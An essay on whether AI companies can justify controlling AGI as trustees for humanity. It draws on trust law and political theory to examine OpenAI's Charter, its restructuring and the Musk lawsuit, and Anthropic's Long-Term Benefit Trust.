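# Trusteeship for humanity as a justification for controlling AGI

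## What it means to hold power in trust

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Whoever builds it first may gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Some of these companies respond to this concern by saying they will hold the technology for the benefit of all humanity. This is a trustee claim, the argument that someone may control a thing because they will use it for the benefit of people who don't control it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the claim in its Charter in the language of trust law: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of loyalty and care that a person owes when managing someone else's affairs. OpenAI's aim was still for AGI to benefit everyone in the mission statement that Gioino (2026) quoted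 in *Fortune* in February 2026. A government that led in AI could make a similar claim.

The promise matters most to people who neither own the company nor vote in the country where it operates. An investor can press the board, and an American can vote or lobby a senator. AGI might change a Malawian schoolteacher's job and her country's economy as much as anyone's, but she has none of these options, so the trustee's promise may be her only protection. *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2015) described people in her position as having a muted voice and no exit when they face powerful foreign states and multinational corporations.

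### The parts of an ordinary trust

Suppose Ana dies and leaves £50,000 for her eight-year-old grandson, Leo. Her will gives the money to a friend, Ruth, to look after until he turns eighteen. Ana is the founder (or "settlor") of the trust, Ruth is the trustee, Leo is the beneficiary and the £50,000 is the trust property. Ruth becomes the legal owner, so her name goes on the account and the bank takes her instructions, but she may not use the money for her own benefit. Under the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, which brought a treaty definition of trusts into British law, trust assets are separate from the trustee's own estate, and the trustee must answer for how she manages them. If Ruth goes bankrupt, her creditors cannot take Leo's money.

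Ruth owes Leo loyalty, so she cannot lend the money to her own café. She owes him care, so she cannot put all of it into her cousin's start-up. She also has to account to him for what she does, which protects her as well as him. In an example from CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform*, a textbook chapter on trust law, a trustee looking after a house that is losing value reports that he has cut the insurance on it. The beneficiary does not object and the court approves the account, so the trustee has a defence if an uninsured loss follows.

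If Ruth breaks her duties, Leo can go to court through an adult acting for him, and a judge can make her repay the money or replace her. The trust ends when Leo turns eighteen, and he can then spend all the money on a motorbike even if Ruth disapproves.

Ruth can be a trustee and still have a personal stake in the matter. The treaty definition allows a trustee to have some rights as a beneficiary, so the law can manage a conflict of interest without automatically disqualifying her. The idea also exists outside English law. In its *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026), the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) lists institutions in 42 countries that may fit the same definition, including civil-law arrangements and the waqf, the Islamic endowment. Benvenisti points out that Gandhi asked the rich to behave as trustees of their wealth for the poor.

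### Changing one part at a time

AGI has no equivalent of Ana, because nobody who owned it handed it to a company for safekeeping; the company set out to build it. A trust is still possible without her, since the law lets an owner declare that she holds her own property in trust. Ruth could set aside £50,000 of her own for Leo. But Ruth would then have chosen the trustee and written the terms, and if the terms turned out to be vague, there would be no will of Ana's to check them against. Trust statutes do impose some duties that founders can't remove. New Mexico's version of the Uniform Trust Code (a model law for American states) lets founders override most of the default rules, but not the trustee's duty to act in good faith. A company that writes its own promise to humanity has no such minimum duty unless some other law imposes one.

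It is also unclear what the company would hold in trust. It can own a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but it cannot own in advance the influence over other people's lives that the model might bring, and no founder could have given it that influence. A promise to hold "AGI" for everyone could create quite different trusts, depending on whether it covers the weights, the profits, or only the decision about when to release the model and to whom.

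A trust for humanity would have eight billion beneficiaries instead of just Leo. In the 1980s West Yorkshire's county council tried to put £400,000 in trust for any or all or some of the county's inhabitants, about 2.5 million people. An English judge held the trust invalid because so large a class made it unworkable, and humanity is roughly 3,200 times larger. Conflicting interests are probably a bigger problem than size. Ruth can usually tell what is good for Leo, but eight billion people want incompatible things from AI, so a trustee for all of them can defend almost any decision by pointing to somebody who gains from it. This makes the trustee's duty of loyalty very loose, whereas Ruth's duty to Leo is strict.

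Finally, if no court could enforce the trust, Ruth might still behave impeccably, but Leo would have only her word for it. English judges recognised this problem two centuries ago in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, the leading case according to ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*. The judge held that, outside charity, "There must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance." Without a court, it also becomes unclear when the trust should end. Leo's trust ends when he turns eighteen, but humanity has no comparable date, so somebody has to decide when it is ready, and by default the trustee does.

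### Four kinds of trust

Lawyers have closed some of these gaps, which is partly why there is more than one kind of trust. Leo's is a private trust, with identifiable beneficiaries who can sue.

A charitable trust serves a public purpose, such as relieving poverty. Because the people it benefits cannot all go to court, a public official usually enforces the trust. In England, that official is the Attorney General.

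A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. English law mostly does not recognise such trusts unless they are charitable, but Delaware, the legal home of many American companies, allows them. Under the text in Justia's *2020 Delaware Code*, the person appointed by the trust's terms can enforce it, and if there is no such person, someone else can be appointed to do so. In the newer wording on CounselStack, a legal database, receiving money from the trust does not by itself make a person a beneficiary.

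A political trust is a government's declared duty to act for a people. Benvenisti traces the idea through John Locke, who called the legislature's authority "a fiduciary power", and the Virginia Declaration of Rights of 1776, which described magistrates as the people's "trustees and servants". "Trust" keeps its general meaning here, but the property-law rules for trusts do not apply, and courts may decline to enforce the duty, as an English court did when the people of the Pacific island of Banaba sued the Crown.

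A promise to humanity could take the form of a charitable, purpose or political trust, and the form largely determines who can enforce it. The people meant to benefit from a charitable or purpose trust usually cannot enforce it themselves.

### Trustees and delegates

In political theory, "trustee" has another meaning, as the opposite of "delegate". A delegate follows the instructions of the people she acts for, while a trustee uses her own judgement about what is good for them. Burke gave the classic defence of trustees in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He told the voters who had just sent him to Parliament that he owed them his judgement, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* associates the delegate view most strongly with James Madison. He doubted that enlightened statesmen would always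 be in power, and wanted representatives who responded to the varied preferences of a large population.

An AI company that acts for humanity cannot be a delegate, since humanity has sent it no instructions. So it is more or less by default a trustee in Burke's sense. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks the old contrast between delegates and trustees combines three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement he relies on, and how far he responds to sanctions. Burke aimed at the good of the whole nation and relied on his own judgement, but Bristol's voters had chosen him and could replace him at the next election. A company that simply declares itself humanity's trustee also aims at the good of the whole and relies on its own judgement, but it faces no election.

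Jane Mansbridge, another theorist in the same entry, distinguishes two meanings of accountability. In the first, representatives explain what they did and why, and in the second, the people they represent can punish them. Mansbridge thinks explanation can provide much of the accountability needed when people were able to pick a representative who already shared their aims. That is a reasonable view of elected politicians, but it does little to support a self-appointed trustee's claim to be accountable, because the people never picked that trustee. A company that publishes many safety reports may still be accountable only in the first sense.

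### The argument for control

The trustee claim is usually made in a sentence or two, and it sounds more solid that way than it does spelled out:

1. The thing is so dangerous, or so decisive, that it matters a great deal who controls it.
2. The people it will affect cannot safely hold it themselves.
3. This holder is able and willing to act for them.
4. So this holder should control it.

The first premise is the easiest to grant for AGI. The second is true in that eight billion people cannot each keep a copy of a dangerous model, but they may still be able to have a say over whoever does keep it. In a democracy, for example, citizens vote for the people who control the country's nuclear warheads. The third premise assumes that the holder is able and willing to act as a trustee now, and will still be willing later, when a great deal of money or a war is at stake. The evidence for that future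 willingness tends to be the holder's own word.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Two rival companies and two rival governments could each be able and willing to act for humanity, and each could use the argument to claim sole control of AGI, but they cannot all be entitled to it. To justify its claim, a company or government would have to show that its sole control would be better than the available alternatives, including shared control and not building AGI yet. It would also have to explain why being the best candidate gives it a right to control AGI.

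A weaker claim is much easier to defend, namely that whoever controls something decisive owes duties to the outsiders it affects. Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, made this case for states, whose decisions regularly shape the lives of foreigners who have no part in them. On this view, governments must at a minimum take those foreigners' interests into account and give them a voice in the decision. They must also accommodate foreign interests where they lose nothing by doing so, and in catastrophes perhaps even where they lose something. Benvenisti calls this "a limiting set of obligations rather than an enabling one", so it gives a powerful state duties but no new power.

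The International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion on climate change similarly described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions to future ones. Present generations already have power over the climate, so the phrase gave them no new power. Its legal force is also modest, because the Court treated the underlying principle as a guide to interpreting other rules. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) nonetheless reads the opinion as support for the view that a state's responsibilities are not purely domestic.

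The stronger claim is that good intentions give a right to control, and people can move to it from the weaker claim without noticing. Someone who takes a neighbour's dog without asking has to feed it, but feeding it well does not make it their dog. Similarly, a company might honour every duty it owes to outsiders and still be unable to explain why it should be in charge. Emperors also moved from the weaker claim to the stronger one. Benvenisti concedes that the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who wrote that the earth belongs to mankind in general, also used the idea to justify European settlement of other people's land.

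Emergencies are the best case for the stronger claim. If a bus driver collapses, a passenger who can drive may take the wheel without being appointed. Her ability and good intentions seem to be enough, but three other conditions also hold: she did not cause the collapse, no better driver was on board, and she gives up the wheel once the bus has stopped. An AI company would struggle to meet the first condition because it is helping to build the danger it offers to manage. Whether it meets the other two is a matter of evidence, and Benvenisti puts the burden of proof on the trustee. He argues that people speak of trust precisely where they cannot check on someone and so have no grounds for confidence. He even prefers "trustee" to softer words like "steward" because its colonial history makes people wary.

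### Seven questions for any trustee

The evidence would consist of answers to seven questions suggested by the parts of Leo's trust. These questions apply to a colonial power or a government as well as to an AI company.

1. **Who appointed the trustee?** Ana chose Ruth. A trustee may also have chosen itself, or owe its place to a body that it controls.
2. **What does it hold?** Control over some of a company's board seats, for instance, is not control over its models.
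3. **For whom?** "Humanity" may or may not include people not yet born, and a trustee may favour some beneficiaries over others.
4. **What conflicts of interest does it have?** Investors, voters and military planners can all want something different from what the beneficiaries need.
5. **What must it report, and to whom?** A duty to report is worth more if the reader can check the facts and ask for more.
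6. **Who can complain and get a remedy?** This includes standing, the right to bring a particular complaint before a court, but also whether the body that hears the complaint can order anything.
7. **How does the arrangement end?** A fixed date or a vote of the beneficiaries takes the decision out of the trustee's hands. If the trustee itself judges when they are ready, it can always find that they need a little longer.

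## OpenAI's promise to humanity and who can enforce it

OpenAI took on the job of looking after AGI for humanity without being asked. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015, after concluding that "someone other than Google" should develop the technology. They agreed that a foundation would own what they built and use it "for the good of the world", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The founders both made the promise and took on the job of keeping it, as if Ana and Ruth in the example of Leo's trust were the same person. But they gave the promise a legal form by making OpenAI, Inc. a Delaware nonprofit corporation with a stated purpose, which a public official can enforce.

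### The Charter of 2018

In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It plans to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. So the mission alone gives OpenAI no reason to be in control. OpenAI gives a reason later, arguing that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to address AGI's impact effectively, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. This may be true, but a lab that races to stay at the cutting edge probably speeds up its rivals too, and OpenAI worries in the Charter about a race that leaves no time for safety precautions.

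The sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity is the boldest in the Charter and one of the vaguest. The word "primary" leaves room for other duties, such as to investors, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would weigh them. It expects to need a lot of money, and promises to act diligently to "minimize conflicts of interest" among its employees and stakeholders. Ruth's duty is stricter, because she couldn't lend Leo's money to her own café without permission from Ana's will or a court, however diligently she tried to keep the conflict small.

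OpenAI also promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". This most naturally refers to what people do with the technology, and less clearly to the power OpenAI would gain simply by having AGI. The word "unduly" also leaves the company to decide how much concentration is too much.

OpenAI's most unusual commitment is to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This partly answers the objection that several companies could all use the trustee argument to claim sole control, since a company that would help a better-placed rival is not claiming that it alone can be trusted. However, OpenAI would judge whether the rival's values were good enough and settle the details case by case, and a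 rival could not demand the help. It is also unclear what the pledge requires if two or three projects are about equally close, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

### The principles of April 2026

Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, published a new statement, *Our principles*, on 26 April 2026. It repeats the mission and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the fiduciary sentence and the pledge to stop competing and assist. The closest it comes to that pledge is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, which does not commit OpenAI to giving up the lead.

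Altman goes further than the Charter on power. He wants "key decisions about AI" to come from democratic processes, "and not just made by AI labs". This is a change of position, at least on paper, because a trustee in Burke's sense can act for people without consulting them. But Altman names no vote, institution or procedure through which people outside the company would decide anything. The means he describes most fully is putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". That access is valuable, but the Malawian schoolteacher could use ChatGPT every day and have no more say over the next model than she has now.

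Under "adaptability", Altman says OpenAI must be ready to change its positions, and promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. He does not explain the two omissions or mention the Charter. He may have seen no need to because he was not withdrawing the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. If so, OpenAI has two statements of principle and no stated rule for which prevails when they conflict. By August 2026 it had also made commitments about the Charter to two American states, and those commitments are harder to revise than a web page.

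### How two states changed the plan

The states became involved because OpenAI wanted to change its structure. Its founders had worried since 2017 that donations could not pay for AGI. In 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary, and OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI capped investors' returns, but set the cap so high that investors would collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the rest. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and agreed to invest another $10 billion in 2023. The nonprofit still had formal control, but in 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit with a stake in an independent company.

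Critics appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates signed an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*, after OpenAI's founding commitment that it would not be organised for private gain. They argued that the charity was useful for its mission because it controlled a company building AGI, and that money could not make up for losing that control. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, pressed the state to protect the charity's assets and put them under independent control. OpenAI replied that it could not raise enough capital under its unusual structure, and that the restructuring would leave the nonprofit extremely well funded.

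The critics got part of what they wanted. OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had spent more than a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. This is the best evidence that a public official can protect a charity's purpose. No private opponent could have forced so large a concession, and a less interested attorney general might have let the original plan through.

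### Who controls OpenAI now

The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is at the top. OpenAI Group, the company below it, builds the models and sells the products. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.

While the Foundation holds special shares called Class N, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. (Anthropic, a rival AI company, gives a separate trust the power to choose most of its board.) The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the Foundation's approval for any change to the company's mission, any sale of its material assets and almost any new class of shares that could vote on directors. These powers don't depend on how much of the company the Foundation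 owns. In 2026 it owned 22.5%, Microsoft 23.3%, and employees and other investors the remaining 54.2%.

The Foundation has the right to choose the people who run the company that holds the weights of OpenAI's current models, but it does not itself hold those weights, or AGI. The Foundation can also use the company's research, models and staff free of charge where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

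On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is much stricter than the usual balancing of interests, but it applies only once somebody has classified a decision as a safety matter. Many important decisions involve both safety and commercial interests, such as bringing a launch forward by a month to beat a competitor.

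The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's powers are serious if it is willing to use them. An AGI that did OpenAI's own research might matter more than one it sold, but it is less clear whether the committee could stop the company from using a powerful model internally without releasing it.

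The obvious weakness is that the same people can supervise the company and run it. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who are not also on the company's board. Kolter counts as one of the two, and everyone else may sit on both boards. California required annual training to remind these directors that their duties are to the mission and not to private interests, but the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers give the training. The Foundation's existing directors choose new ones, and neither state gave any outsider a seat. A Foundation director who wanted to remove the company's management would therefore have to persuade colleagues, most of whom are allowed to be directors of the company too.

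The arrangement has no set end. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, and with them its control, without asking the beneficiaries. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" doesn't define when the mission is complete either, so OpenAI could build AGI, make it widely available and still be humanity's trustee decades later.

### What the states can require

The conditions give the Charter more weight than it would have as a web page. Delaware obtained a commitment that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, while California requires only that the company publish the Charter. Together, these conditions make it hard for OpenAI to treat Altman's 2026 principles as a replacement, and they are the closest thing to a legal basis for the assist pledge. But neither state barred OpenAI from editing the Charter. California must receive notice before the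 Foundation agrees to change the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation, but that is a separate legal document from the Charter. If OpenAI deleted the fiduciary sentence from the Charter and then followed the new version, it could argue that it was still complying, and a court might have to decide which version the commitments refer to.

OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Its senior managers must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the office twice a year. These meetings could be more useful than the public report because officials can ask follow-up questions, but the public doesn't attend them.

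California must also receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a significant cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can demand more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but can't veto the change. An attorney general who objected would have three weeks to negotiate or go to court against one of the best-funded companies in the world. California did, however, reserve all its other legal rights, and it made its decision not to object conditional on OpenAI having supplied accurate information.

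### A representative for eight billion people

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. Attorney General Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, noted that in OpenAI's case they are "all of humanity". An official elected in a state of about a million residents therefore represents about eight billion other people in this matter.

A nurse in Nairobi who thinks OpenAI is about to release a model that will make it easier to start an epidemic can write to the attorney general of Delaware or California. So can a translator in Seoul who thinks the Foundation has stopped supervising the company. If the attorney general does nothing, neither can vote against her or make her explain herself, and she has no obligation to find out what people in Kenya or South Korea want. She may still do the job well, but she represents them as a trustee,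 so they are relying on one trustee they cannot control to check another.

The second trustee has conflicts of interest as well. California's agreement opens with a list of OpenAI's benefits to the state, including thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic impact a year, and it also keeps the company's headquarters there. Jennings praised a deal that would let OpenAI "remain a global innovator". State officials can properly want local jobs, but if safety required OpenAI to shrink, or if foreigners and Californians wanted different things from it, the official who speaks for humanity would have a reason to favor their own voters. Having two attorneys general helps because one can act when the other won't, but both answer to American voters.

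Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees, partly because attorneys general could not practically police every charity alone. It still excluded the general public, mainly to prevent harassing lawsuits. Under current American doctrine, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied to OpenAI, public officials, fellow or successor trustees, founders of the trust and others with a special interest can sue. Someone whose only interest is one shared with everyone on Earth is very unlikely to qualify. The World Court ruled similarly against Ethiopia and Liberia in 1966, when they tried to hold South Africa to its duties in a neighbouring territory.

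There are good reasons for the rule. If anyone could sue, OpenAI might face thousands of contradictory lawsuits, some from competitors, and the charity's money would go to lawyers. California's agreement records that the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to its "public beneficiaries", in accordance with Delaware law, which comes fairly close to the duty to humanity in OpenAI's Charter. The company's directors owe no equivalent duty. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations rules out a duty to a person just because she has an interest in the public benefit. The duty to humanity therefore lies with the Foundation, one level above the company that has the models, and humanity cannot enforce it.

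### *Musk v. Altman*

One private person, Musk, did get as far as a trial. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had broken its two terms, which were to remain a nonprofit and to be open source, sharing its technology openly.

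In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring because it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed at all, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But Local News Matters also quoted her view that "significant and irreparable harm" follows when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit.

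The judge's rulings on standing depended on whose rights Musk was asserting. In May 2025 she dismissed the claims he brought on behalf of the nonprofit itself. In January 2026 she let him continue as a donor enforcing the terms of his own gift. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a donor sued over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the University of California, Los Angeles had failed to fill with a qualified person. OpenAI objected that Musk had made a general gift with no special terms, so it created no trust. The judge thought the evidence was mixed enough to need a trial.

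Some of that evidence bears on how far to rely on a trustee's good intentions. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because that would turn out to be a lie if they switched three months later. Two months earlier he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" These are the private thoughts of someone under pressure, and no court has found that he deceived anybody, but they show one of the founders considering his own fortune while deciding the future of a charity for humanity. Musk's motives look mixed too. In February 2018 he suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and using Tesla as a "cash cow".

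Musk was also an awkward representative for the beneficiaries. In January 2026 he sought more than $100 billion from the nonprofit for himself. Three weeks before the trial he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and supervise OpenAI's future products and deals. OpenAI (2026) replied in a court filing that he was once again suing on the nonprofit's behalf without standing, and that his plan would displace the attorneys general, "under whose jurisdiction the OpenAI nonprofit remains subject". It added that under California law only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general could seek a director's removal. This is a strong legal argument, and it means that, on OpenAI's own account, the company is accountable to two state officials for its fiduciary duty to humanity.

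The trial lasted three weeks and had a nine-person jury whose verdict was advisory. On 18 May 2026, the jurors decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). So no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI breached one.

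Musk had three years to sue once he knew enough to do so, and the two sides disputed when that was. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018. Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. Such deadlines are reasonable in most disputes but poorly suited to a long-term promise to humanity. A trustee may drift from its purpose in small steps, none of which seems worth a lawsuit, and by the time the change is unmistakable, the deadline for challenging the early steps may have passed. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* made the related point that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce the duties of nonprofits.

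Musk said he would appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder (2026). The judge had already suggested that an appeal might be hard to win. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk won an order in July that could let a second set of claims go ahead. Those claims concern competition and advertising, so winning all of them would not settle what OpenAI owes humanity.

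### Selling shares to the public

The verdict also removed an obstacle to a stock market listing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork that would allow one, but had not decided on timing and thought some of its plans would be easier as a private company. The report put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. The company was still private that autumn.

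At that price the Foundation's stake would be worth roughly $190 billion. OpenAI treats this wealth as an answer to its critics. In a statement in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, it called the Foundation "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever". The money could do enormous good, for instance by paying for medical research or defences against pandemics. But the stake also gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company it supervises. If the safety committee halted an important release and the company's value fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors could sincerely believe that letting the release go ahead would serve humanity.

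Listing OpenAI on a stock exchange would leave the Class N shares and the safety rule in place unless OpenAI changed them first. It would add many new shareholders, most of whom would presumably want a profit, and the law would require regular disclosures to them. It would also make the right to sue much cheaper to acquire. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation can challenge how its directors balance profit against the public benefit only if they own at least 2% of the company, which for OpenAI would cost about $17 billion. Once a company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough, wherever the investor lives. People without shares could still only write to Delaware.

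## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The OpenAI Foundation would lose billions of dollars if it supervised OpenAI strictly enough to reduce the company's value. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to avoid this conflict of interest by setting up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and would gradually gain the power to choose most of the company's board.

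Anthropic's seven founders, who had left OpenAI in 2020, made their company a public benefit corporation with the stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". When it announced the trust, Anthropic argued that this legal form was not enough, because only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them. Customers and workers can bargain with a company, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for harm it causes them. Anthropic expected AI to have unprecedentedly large effects on the public, both good and bad. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", who could elect and remove directors without seeking a higher share price.

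This is a good argument for some check on investors, and it describes the Malawian schoolteacher's position well. But it is a weaker argument for giving the vote to five experts, as Anthropic did. If the problem is that the public has no vote, the obvious remedy is to look for a way to give it one.

### Five trustees and one share

The trustees hold a single Class T share, which lets them elect and remove directors. It pays them nothing and they can't sell it. They would therefore lose no money if they replaced some directors and Anthropic's value halved as a result, which puts them in a much better position than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation.

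Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, compares this to the way a hospital's directors replace themselves. The three were the outside lawyers who designed the trust, and their 2023 description is still one of the most detailed. Trustees serve one-year terms because the designers wanted trustees to reassess their colleagues often. But short terms could also make it easy to drop an awkward trustee without giving a reason.

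Turnover has been high. By October 2026, only one of the original five trustees was left: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined, but nine months later he was not among the four trustees named in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and the fifth seat was empty.

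They are distinguished people, but none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, as the founding trustee Paul Christiano was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's stock market filing closely, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees' backgrounds may be fine for picking sensible directors, but they would matter more if the directors said a new model was safe and the trustees had to decide whether to believe them.

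To decide that, they would depend on information from the company. They have a right to ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. These rights are probably stronger than California's over OpenAI, since the trustees can follow up by replacing directors. But unlike Ruth, who had to account to Leo for what she did with his money, the trustees don't have to publish any reports of their own, so the public may never learn what they asked Anthropic for or whether they got it.

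### A purpose instead of beneficiaries

The trust is a Delaware purpose trust. Its trustees must ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its public benefit purpose, so the trust's purpose isn't simply humanity's benefit. If Ana's will had told Ruth to responsibly balance Leo's interests against those of her café's investors, Ruth could have lent the café some of the money, and Leo would have struggled to show that she had done anything wrong.

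Under the terms that Morley and colleagues described, Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough part of the company for long enough. Humanity appears in the trust's purpose but, unlike Leo, has no standing to sue. The designers also didn't mention any public official with a role like the one the attorneys general have with OpenAI.

If the trustees became too cautious and blocked a profitable product, the company and its big investors would have the right to complain and a strong reason to do so. If the trustees became too relaxed about risk, the same people would still have that right but much less reason to use it. A group of investors who cared a lot about safety might sue anyway, but the nurse in Nairobi could not. Now that Anthropic is listed, an outsider with $2 million of its shares could also sue, but only over the directors' conduct,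 not the trustees'.

Stockholders can also change the trust. The designers described three ways to amend it in 2023:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The size of this majority would grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

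Anthropic defended the third route as a "failsafe" for an experiment. It said that people rarely get something like this right on the first try, and that it was not yet ready to hold the trust up as an example for others. This concern is reasonable, because somebody should be able to overrule Anthropic's trustees if they go badly wrong. Fortune (2026) reported on scholars who warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars worry that such guardians may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they were appointed to do.

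The difficulty is who can overrule the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that the failsafe "safeguards the interests of stockholders", the people the trust was supposed to counterbalance. The 2026 arrangements seem to have moved this power closer to the company's own staff. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters, and Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, but the trust might need to restrain them too. Outsiders also had difficulty checking the details, since Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026. The LessWrong writer called on the company to do so, because its stated purpose is to benefit the public.

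### How a board vote would go

In its October filing, *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic used an important qualifier when it wrote that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a group of directors who make up a majority of the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the same division of power on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

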